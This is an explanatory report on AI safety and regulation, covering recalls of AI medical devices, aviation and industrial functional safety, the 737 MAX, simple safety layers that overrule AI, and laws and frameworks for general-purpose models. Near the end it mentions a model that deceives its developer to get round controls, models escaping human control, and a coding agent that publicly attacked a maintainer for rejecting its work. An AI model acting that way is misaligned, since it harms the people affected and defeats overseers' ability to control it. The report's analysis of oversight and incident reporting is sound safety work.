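*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best overall count of faults found after clearance. It checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 109 of those recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. Of all the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Over half of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

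Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. This does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, because companies that test on patients may also be more careful in other ways, and some may have tested without publicly reporting it. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch quickly, but these companies may also sell more devices and have more staff looking for faults.

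An early recall is partly a success, since somebody found the fault. The figures also leave out repairs that companies released as ordinary software updates. But with so many recalls in the first year, patients and doctors seem to be doing testing that could have come earlier. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring trials before sale, or issuing clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would add a stage gate after a device goes on sale, which 510(k) lacks.

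Reports of injuries are harder to interpret. Reuters examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. In the device's first three years or so on the market, before that change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other problems, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

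The two stroke patients have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injury. The reports cannot settle this because they omit the number of operations before and after the change, which is needed to calculate a rate, and because several reports may describe the same event. The increase is large enough to justify a proper investigation, which would need records of what the screen showed the surgeon at each moment.

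Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of these reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The agency has fewer people to follow them up. Current and former staff say about 15 of the 40 scientists in its main unit for assessing AI were laid off or left in early 2025, although the government says it is recruiting again.

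### Why records seldom blame the software

Hospitals rely heavily on patients, families and staff to report when something has gone wrong. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, explain that this works badly for AI because patients often don't know that a program played any part in their care. Staff may not know either, or may trust the program too much to suspect it. If a program fails to flag a patient, there is no alert for anyone to question. The incident report then describes a delayed diagnosis, and investigators look at the doctor. Frequent updates make mistakes even harder to trace, because the version at fault may have been replaced by the time anyone looks.

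Duke Health in North Carolina has added an AI flag to its ordinary system for reporting safety problems. The flag depends on someone suspecting the software and ticking it. When they do, a clinician who specialises in AI joins the review, along with the people responsible for that program. Duke also counts near misses, which are more common than injuries and can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

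To catch other failures, Joyce and colleagues recommend measuring each program's performance continuously and reviewing the program when it crosses a preset limit. They also want hospitals to keep a list of every AI tool in use, test each one on local patients, and plan how staff will work if they have to switch it off. Few of these practices are standard. Many hospitals lack the expertise, and it is often unclear whether the hospital or the supplier should monitor the program. A large university hospital may manage all this, but a small rural one using the same program may have nobody to check it.

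### Could a medical AI failure kill many people?

A sudden disaster that kills 50 people is less likely in medicine than in many other fields, because staff treat patients one at a time and usually notice dramatic harm. Between 1985 and 1987, faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that did not use AI, gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. The manufacturer at first denied that overdoses were possible, but the number of victims stayed small because only 11 machines were in use. To kill dozens of people quickly, a program would probably have to control something like drug doses in many hospitals, act without human review, and receive a bad update everywhere at once.

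Deaths that accumulate slowly across many hospitals are a more realistic danger. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same program to decide which patients need urgent attention. Each admits 20,000 patients a year, of whom 2% normally die. In a typical year, chance alone changes the number of deaths by about 20 at one hospital and about 140 across all 50.

| Death rate with a faulty program | Extra deaths a year in one hospital | Extra deaths a year in all 50 |
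|---|---|---|
| 2.01% | 2 | 100 |
| 2.2% | 40 | 2,000 |

In the first case, the fault kills 100 people a year, and nobody could find it by counting deaths, even with figures from every hospital. In the second, a single hospital might attribute 40 extra deaths to a bad winter, but the combined figures would clearly show the problem. Pooling data is therefore one of the most useful precautions. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that collects results from some AI tools across hospitals, but most kinds of medical AI have no such registry.

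Pooled data are much more informative when some hospitals have the program and others do not. A staged rollout allows that comparison until every hospital has the program, and the comparison is more reliable if hospitals receive it in random order. Vioxx was on sale for five years, but it still took a trial with a placebo group to settle whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks.

Different products can also share a fault if they are built on the same general-purpose model. In its paper, the FDA asks how device makers would detect that another company had changed the model their product is built on. Faults would be hardest to detect in a chatbot that people consult at home. If an update made it slightly too likely to tell people with chest pain to wait until morning, hospitals would record only that some patients arrived late and would not see the conversations that explained why.

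## How do aviation, factories and power grids keep automation safe?

Before an automatic system goes into service, engineers at aircraft makers and chemical companies list the ways its failure could kill people, set a maximum acceptable rate for each, and design the system to stay below that rate. This is called functional safety, and it starts earlier than in hospitals, which mostly find out that a program is harmful by counting harmed patients afterwards. Functional safety has a good record with conventional electronics and software, but it requires engineers to know in advance what a system should do in every situation, which is much harder with AI that has learned from data.

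### Setting a tolerable failure rate

The main general safety standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC (2022) treats risk as a combination of how often a harmful event happens and how severe it is. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on their society's current values, so deciding which risks are tolerable is partly political.

Suppose a chemical reactor's ordinary controls fail to contain the pressure once every five years on average, and an explosion would kill several workers. If the company and its regulator will accept one explosion in 10,000 years, a separate shutdown system may fail in at most one of every 2,000 such emergencies. The standard groups these requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial safety equipment, gives failure limits per emergency for systems that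 have to act no more than once a year. Systems that act more often or continuously have failure limits per hour instead.

| Level | Dangerous failures, if rarely needed | Dangerous failures, if often needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | fewer than 1 in 10 emergencies | fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | fewer than 1 in 100 | fewer than 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 | fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
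| SIL 4 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 | fewer than 1 in 100 million hours |

The reactor's shutdown system needs SIL 3. For hardware, engineers calculate the failure rate from how often each valve, relay and sensor fails and how often staff test it. No company could prove that the system meets SIL 3 by waiting for emergencies, because the rule of three would require 6,000 emergencies without a failure, which would take about 30,000 years at one reactor.

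Carmakers use a variant, ISO 26262, which rates each hazard by severity (how badly people would be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (how easily the driver could still avoid harm). A steering system that locks at motorway speed gets the top rating on all three, so it needs the strictest of four levels of care. If it could lock only at parking speed, the rating would be lower because the driver could stop.

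These calculations work for parts that wear out, which software doesn't. Software faults are systematic, meaning that they are there from the start and cause a failure whenever the right conditions arise. In the related standard for machinery, the hourly limits cover only random hardware failures, according to Pilz's *IEC 62061*. For software, the standards regulate how people work, and some of those requirements depend on the SIL, as Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* explains.

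### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation has the strictest well-known safety target. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems once caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 system failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they limited each failure to a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

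*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shows how the agency applies the target. A catastrophic failure, which would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane, may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which might kill a small number of people, and once in 100,000 hours for a major one, which might injure passengers or make the crew's work significantly harder.

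The FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely. Designers usually get the risk down to one catastrophe in a billion hours by ensuring that two things must go wrong together to cause one. For example, a hidden fault might be present at most a thousandth of the time, while the part it leaves unprotected fails once in a million hours. Multiplying the two gives one in a billion hours, but only if the failures are independent, so the FAA also asks designers to search for common causes.

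The FAA accepts that complex systems may be impossible to test exhaustively, so for these it relies on development assurance, which means strictly controlling how engineers specify, write and check a system. The controls are stricter where a failure would be worse. The software standard DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A, the most critical, and 26 for level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should copy this documentation because it lets outsiders audit the work.

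Nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives reduces failures to one in a billion hours. The best argument for the method is its long record in service. Its main weakness is that it checks software against its requirements, so it doesn't catch mistakes in the requirements themselves.

### The 737 MAX

The software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes used fixed rules, not machine learning, and it followed those rules correctly. The safety process described above still approved a plane that one faulty sensor could bring down.

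In 2011 American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, ordered hundreds of Airbus planes, many with new fuel-saving engines. To compete, Boeing decided within weeks to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new plane. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, the engines had to go further forward and higher up, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS to counter this. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal surface on the tail to push the nose down.

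The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of signal to activate, and could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version could move the surface by 2.5 degrees at a time based on a single sensor, and could do so again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it.

Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, which made relying on a single sensor acceptable. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds, but hadn't tested this with the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off at the same time. According to the congressional committee that later investigated, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The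 FAA left much of the assessment to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. It also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who decided on training did not know about the stronger version of MCAS.

Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed that training. Staff who described MCAS as a significant new function would have risked triggering the discount.

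On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had survived the same fault on the same plane by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail surface. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to do the same if the fault recurred. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a repair, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the planes kept flying while Boeing worked on the repair. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the power as instructed, but then could not move the surface by hand at the speed the plane was flying. The plane crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

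China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States did two days after that. When the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared two sensors, activated only once per event and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. In 2021, Boeing paid $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Congress tightened the certification rules. One of its instructions was that makers clearly document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond, and the FAA's 2024 guidance implements it. If pilots may not react in time, the maker has to consider the consequences and work out what to change.

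The rule against single failures would have blocked this design if Boeing had rated the hazard correctly. The gradual rollout limited the number of deaths, since fewer than 400 of the several thousand planes on order were in service when the MAX was grounded. But it did not help much, because the first clear warning was a crash that killed 189 people, and the MAX kept flying until a second crash.

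### Why learned systems do not fit

Engineers cannot write a complete list of requirements for a machine-learning system. If they could write down exactly which patterns of pixels are a runway, they would not need to train a network to recognise one. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft companies, describes how this undermines the usual checks. An inspector can read a line of code and ask which requirement it serves, but a network's weights mean nothing to a human reader. Measuring how much of the program the tests have exercised is also useless, because every input passes through all of the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage.

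Redundancy is also much less useful for neural networks. A backup pump adds safety because two pumps rarely break in the same minute, but two copies of a network will misread the same image in the same way. A separately trained second network helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

Language models are even harder to assess. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI site by a member of a European standards group, argues that engineers cannot apply the carmakers' analysis to them. Engineers cannot confidently rate the severity of a failure without knowing what the model can do, the model has no separate parts to analyse, and controllability declines as people hand over more of the work. The piece dates from the time of GPT-4, but the last point still holds, since agents now do far more without supervision. Engineers can still rate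 the hazards of a particular use, which partly answers the objection. If a language model can only draft maintenance notes that an engineer then checks, the worst outcome does not depend much on what else the model can do.

European and American regulators have both started with uses where a failure would do little damage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept no learned components at the two most critical levels, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It asks for "learning assurance", which includes evidence that the training data cover the intended conditions, tests on separate data, and limits on how much worse the system could perform on new inputs. The version on the aircraft has to stay fixed after training.

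The FAA began with individual cases. One of the first was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that suggests a cruising altitude. A bad suggestion would mostly waste fuel, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Collins described the conditions in which the network would operate, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could meet the existing rules. Both approaches are a form of gradual deployment in which regulators allow networks to perform more critical functions over time, instead of just allowing more people to use them. They are cautious, but success with altitude advice is weak evidence that a network could safely land the plane.

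### A simple layer that can overrule the AI

Engineers don't have to verify the AI if something simpler can stop it from doing harm. The AI proposes an action, and a small conventional program checks it against fixed limits. If the action would break a limit, the program blocks it or hands control to a basic backup. Only the checker and the backup then need the highest level of assurance, and both can be small enough to specify and test thoroughly. Google used this arrangement in 2018 when it gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in some of its data centres. The local control system checked each instruction against its own safety limits, and staff could return to ordinary automation at any time.

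The AI's quality still matters even with a checker. Suppose the AI at each plant gives one dangerous command a year and the checker misses one in 1,000. One plant would have an accident about once in 1,000 years, and 200 plants would have one every five years. If an update led the AI to give ten dangerous commands a year, the 200 plants with the same checker would have two accidents a year.

A safety layer also needs a limit it can measure and a safe state to put the system in. A reactor has both, because a temperature sensor can trigger a valve that shuts off the feed. A plane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be able to fly. A measurable limit is harder to identify for an agent that writes software or answers medical questions, because harmful and harmless outputs can look alike. The layer must also have its own source of information. MCAS was itself a simple program that could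 override the pilot, and it relied on a single sensor, which was broken.

Limiting where a system runs reduces what the layer has to cover. For instance, a company can restrict a learned controller to one process at normal pressure and have it switch itself off outside those conditions, just as a robotaxi company can keep its cars off freeways.

### Which rules are in force

The established rules are in force, but most rules written specifically for AI are still proposals or advice. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report, sorts AI components into those that existing safety standards can cover, those they can cover only with extra measures, and those they cannot yet cover. A fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation in 2025.

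EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI, from analysing information in the background to operating with little or no human intervention. The agency published its first proposed rules, which cover systems that assist people or work with them, in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to individual parts of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance on more advanced automation and on systems that learn by trial and error.

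The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In August 2025, the two bodies writing it, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025), were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, now due on 31 December.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, functional safety | in force; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
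| US rule on catastrophic failures in large aircraft | in force and binding |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, AI and functional safety | published in 2024; advice only |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety | published in 2024; a plan, with approvals case by case |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | published in 2024; guidance |
| EASA's first AI rules | proposed, not adopted |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, machine learning in aircraft | draft |

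There is currently no standard way to get approval for a machine-learning system whose failure could crash an airliner. Aviation avoids such accidents mainly by not yet allowing AI in roles where it could cause them.

### Power grids, water and chemical plants

Industrial sites do not need a certificate for each new program, so AI can spread there faster. The most detailed advice for their operators is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries published together. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as valves, pumps and circuit breakers.

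Most AI in these places gives warnings or forecasts. Britain's electricity system operator, for example, uses learned forecasts of solar power, and water companies use learned models to find leaks. Operators also use conventional machine learning to look for early signs of machine failure, and some small controllers run learned models to spot odd readings or balance loads. Language models are mostly used in the business offices, on data exported from the plant.

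Direct control by AI is less common, but it has begun. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a machine-learning controller run part of a chemical plant for 35 days, and it went into permanent use there the next year. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit such control unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before anybody notices it. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. For example, a language model could output a false but plausible pressure reading that leads an operator to take the wrong action.

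The agencies recommend testing new systems away from live equipment first, then on realistic hardware, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff need to keep practising manual operation, or the manual fallback won't work in practice. The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no standing connection back to the plant. A forecasting error then can't directly move a valve, although a person may still act on the forecast.

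Physical limits are the most dependable protection, because they work even when every computer gives the wrong command. If an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, the company can install a pump too small to deliver a poisonous amount and a separate chlorine sensor that shuts off the supply if the level gets too high. Chemical plants have relief valves that open under pressure without any software. Power grids have protective relays that disconnect a line within a fraction of a second, but this can overload other lines and may spread the fault.

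All of this advice is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards were mostly designed for office systems. They also warn that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. No public register lists which plants and grids use AI for control, so it is hard to judge how many operators follow the advice.

### Standards written after disasters

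Many safety rules came only after people had died, although people who trust standards to prevent AI disasters often cite aviation. Behrens and Özcan give the example of American dams in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. Congress passed a safety law for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam two years earlier. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

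Power grid rules also became stricter after an accident. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise that their lines were failing. The blackout spread to about 50 million people, and researchers later estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. The reliability standards for American grids, which had been voluntary, became mandatory in 2007.

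Regulators can write a good safety standard in advance when they can describe the failure they want to prevent. In the 1960s, British regulators set a limit of one fatal accident per 10 million automatic landings before airlines began using automatic landing in fog with passengers on board. They could set this limit because they knew what an unsafe landing was and could measure how far each plane strayed from the runway's centre line.

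Safety standards are much better at preventing repeat accidents than first ones. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that the risk of death per airline boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Better engines, radar and training also contributed, so standards don't explain the whole decline. But investigators examined nearly every crash, and regulators could require the whole industry to fix the problems they found.

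Numerical safety limits are less reassuring when accidents are too rare to show whether reactors meet them. American nuclear regulators require operators to show that a reactor will suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, according to Behrens and Özcan, and France's limit is ten times stricter. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Most of the world's reactors never had to meet the American limit, but Fukushima shows that a plant can satisfy its own regulator and still be unsafe. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found officials and companies in Japan overlooked uncomfortable evidence while formally complying with the rules.

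AI developers can adopt much from these industries without waiting for a disaster, including independent shutdown systems, the ban on single points of failure and the practice of investigating near misses. But they have no equivalent of the decades of accident reports from which aviation engineers learned which failures to list.

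## What do laws and standards require of general-purpose AI?

No law in Europe or the United States requires developers of general-purpose models to show that dangerous failures are rarer than a set limit, as aircraft makers must. The laws mostly require developers to decide which dangers to look for, write down how they will handle them, and report some of what goes wrong. Voluntary standards and the companies' own policies supplement these laws.

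| Rules | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own safety frameworks | mostly the developer | nothing, unless a law makes the framework enforceable |
| AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency | nobody | nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | a certifier that the company hires | loss of the certificate |
| White House accord, September 2026 | an auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board | no stated penalty |
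| Paris Call, November 2026 | nobody in particular | nothing |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | the European Commission | orders to restrict or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | the state's attorney general | fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | a new state office and the attorney general | fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

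### Companies' own safety frameworks

At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do as its models become more capable. Most of these frameworks rely on if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain ability, the developer adds certain safeguards before going further. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer that finds this ability tightens its security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time. It then assesses the remaining risk, sometimes in a safety case, and decides whether to release the model.

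These thresholds are a kind of stage gate, and they have had some effect. In 2025, several companies applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Some frameworks also include a point at which the company stops release or development. For instance, Meta's 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model in its "high" risk tier and called for halting development of one in the "critical" tier.

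The frameworks address misuse more than accidents. Most concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and models that can do AI research on their own. Google's and xAI's also cover models that escape human control, which would count as an accident here, and Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, such as insecure code. But a model that occasionally recommends a fatal dose would not reach most companies' thresholds, because these measure what a model can do, not how often it goes wrong. Even the numerical thresholds, at xAI and the smaller developer Magic, are scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

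Nobody outside a company has to agree with its decision to accept a risk. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits and no established way to check, before release, whether a developer was right to accept a risk. They also cite a study that found companies had kept only some of their earlier voluntary commitments. A company can also rewrite its safety framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

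Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which is meant to bring in some outside checking, in September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, with independent audits and stronger internal controls. The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and set up an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Their minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts work on 1 January may have little to audit against for a month. The companies write these standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

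The Paris Call is even less strict. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

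### Voluntary standards

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. Under the framework, an organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where they could arise, measures them and acts on the results. The organisation decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Companies cannot be certified against the framework, so their claims to follow it are hard to check.

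ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, does allow companies to be certified. An auditor checks that the company has a working system for managing AI, with named people in charge, written risk assessments and regular reviews. The audit can expose a company that has no process. But like UL 4600 for driverless cars, the standard sets no limit on risk, so a customer cannot tell from a certificate whether a particular model is safe.

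According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), this standard and its companion on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, mostly address AI built for a single purpose. In the first step, a company states the intended use of its system and who is likely to use it. This is already difficult for a general-purpose model, which has too many uses to list.

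### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of the laws in force. It has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, then assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

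A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how a company can meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to define tiers of risk in advance, say which they would not accept, and send the Commission a safety report on each new model by the time they release it. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but Meta had not. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

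The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can examine models itself and order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market, much as an aviation regulator can ground a type of aircraft. Such an order would work well for a model that the company hosts, but the company could not recall published weights.

Separate EU rules cover high-risk uses, such as AI that helps run a power grid, chooses job applicants or forms part of a medical device. These may matter more for preventing large accidents than the rules for models, because they apply where a failure would hurt people. They require risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and a suitable level of accuracy. But the EU has postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law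 Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until December 2027, a company that connects a general-purpose model to a waterworks in Europe has to follow the rules for waterworks, but few rules written for AI.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation for not following it. This makes a voluntary promise binding, although the fine is small for a company of that size. The law does not say how safe the framework has to make the models, so a developer can comply by making weak commitments and keeping them.

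New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around laws of this type, which require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

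Federal proposals became stricter during 2026. An early bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Part of it became the FRONTIER Act, which originally required independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By December, Congress had a revised FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

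The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is close to a law on AI accidents. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two have none.

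Requiring approval before release is a serious check on developers only if the tester can keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar proposal, in which the government's tester would be CAISI, a small centre within the Commerce Department. If the centre is short of staff, it must either delay releases or approve them without proper testing. The institute also questions the plan to build up a private testing industry, since there are only about five leading developers and government testing could be faster and more independent.

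### A plan instead of a failure rate

Aviation also relies on process requirements, such as the 71 objectives for critical flight software. But there, the FAA decides how rare a catastrophic failure must be, and a plane cannot carry passengers until the agency is satisfied. A developer of general-purpose models sets its own risk limit, judges whether it has met that limit, and in most places can release the model without anyone's permission.

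A law could easily limit how often a chatbot may fail, but no developer can yet test one for long enough to show that it meets a strict limit. Until they can, rules about process are a reasonable substitute. These rules make companies look for problems and keep records that an investigator or court can use, but following them doesn't show that the remaining risk is small.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to get closer to a numerical estimate of AI risk. When engineers apply probabilistic risk assessment to a nuclear plant, they trace each chain of events that could damage the core, estimate the probability of every step and combine these probabilities. They can do this because a plant consists of pumps, valves and breakers whose failure rates they know or can model. A neural network has no such parts, and it may also fail in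 ways the assessment left out, for example by meeting its goal in a manner its designers did not expect.

The adapted method therefore starts from a system's capabilities, the knowledge it contains and what it can access. Assessors trace paths from each of these to possible harms, and work backwards from harms to their causes. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, usually a factor of ten wide, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A spreadsheet then combines the estimates into a report card.

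These bands widen quickly when they are combined. Suppose an AI agent sets the chemical dose at a waterworks. Assessors think it will order a poisonous dose once every 10 to 100 years, that staff will miss between one in 10 and one in 100 such orders, and that the physical limit on the pump will fail between one time in 100 and one in 1,000. If the steps are independent, poisoned water would reach the town once every 10,000 to 10 million years. The assessors could not tell whether the waterworks met a legal limit of once in a million years. They could still see which step to improve, and an outsider could challenge each estimate, which is hard to do with a framework that only rates a risk as "moderate".

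Ziosi and colleagues list the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They sort the problems into those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people know what to do but have not done it. Stricter enforcement would solve only the last kind. They propose no solutions, and warn that a stage may have few listed problems only because researchers have hardly studied it.

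### What companies must report

Gradual deployment and good standards both rely on reports of small failures, so it matters a great deal which failures companies have to report.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| | a death | 10 days |
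| | other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | similar incidents | 72 hours |
| White House demand, October 2026 | rogue behaviour and security incidents | immediately |

Most of these deadlines are short enough to be useful, but the triggers for reporting are a bigger problem. Gomez and colleagues tested ten incidents and found that common criteria miss serious cases. They point out that the EU Act and SB 53 mostly require a report only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model must report it if someone is hurt. The one exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. By contrast, countries must report a single case of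 smallpox to the World Health Organization without waiting to see whether it spreads.

The researchers tested the incidents against their own eight criteria, not the wording of the laws. Under these criteria, five of the ten incidents needed international escalation, two needed an alert and three needed neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an obvious link to AI, such as a campaign in which state-backed hackers used Anthropic's coding agent. They worked less well for gradual harm and near misses. One of the alerts concerned a coding agent that had researched a software maintainer and publicly attacked them for rejecting its work. The second step ruled out military targeting systems, because existing regulations exclude them, and would presumably have ruled out the Minab strike too.

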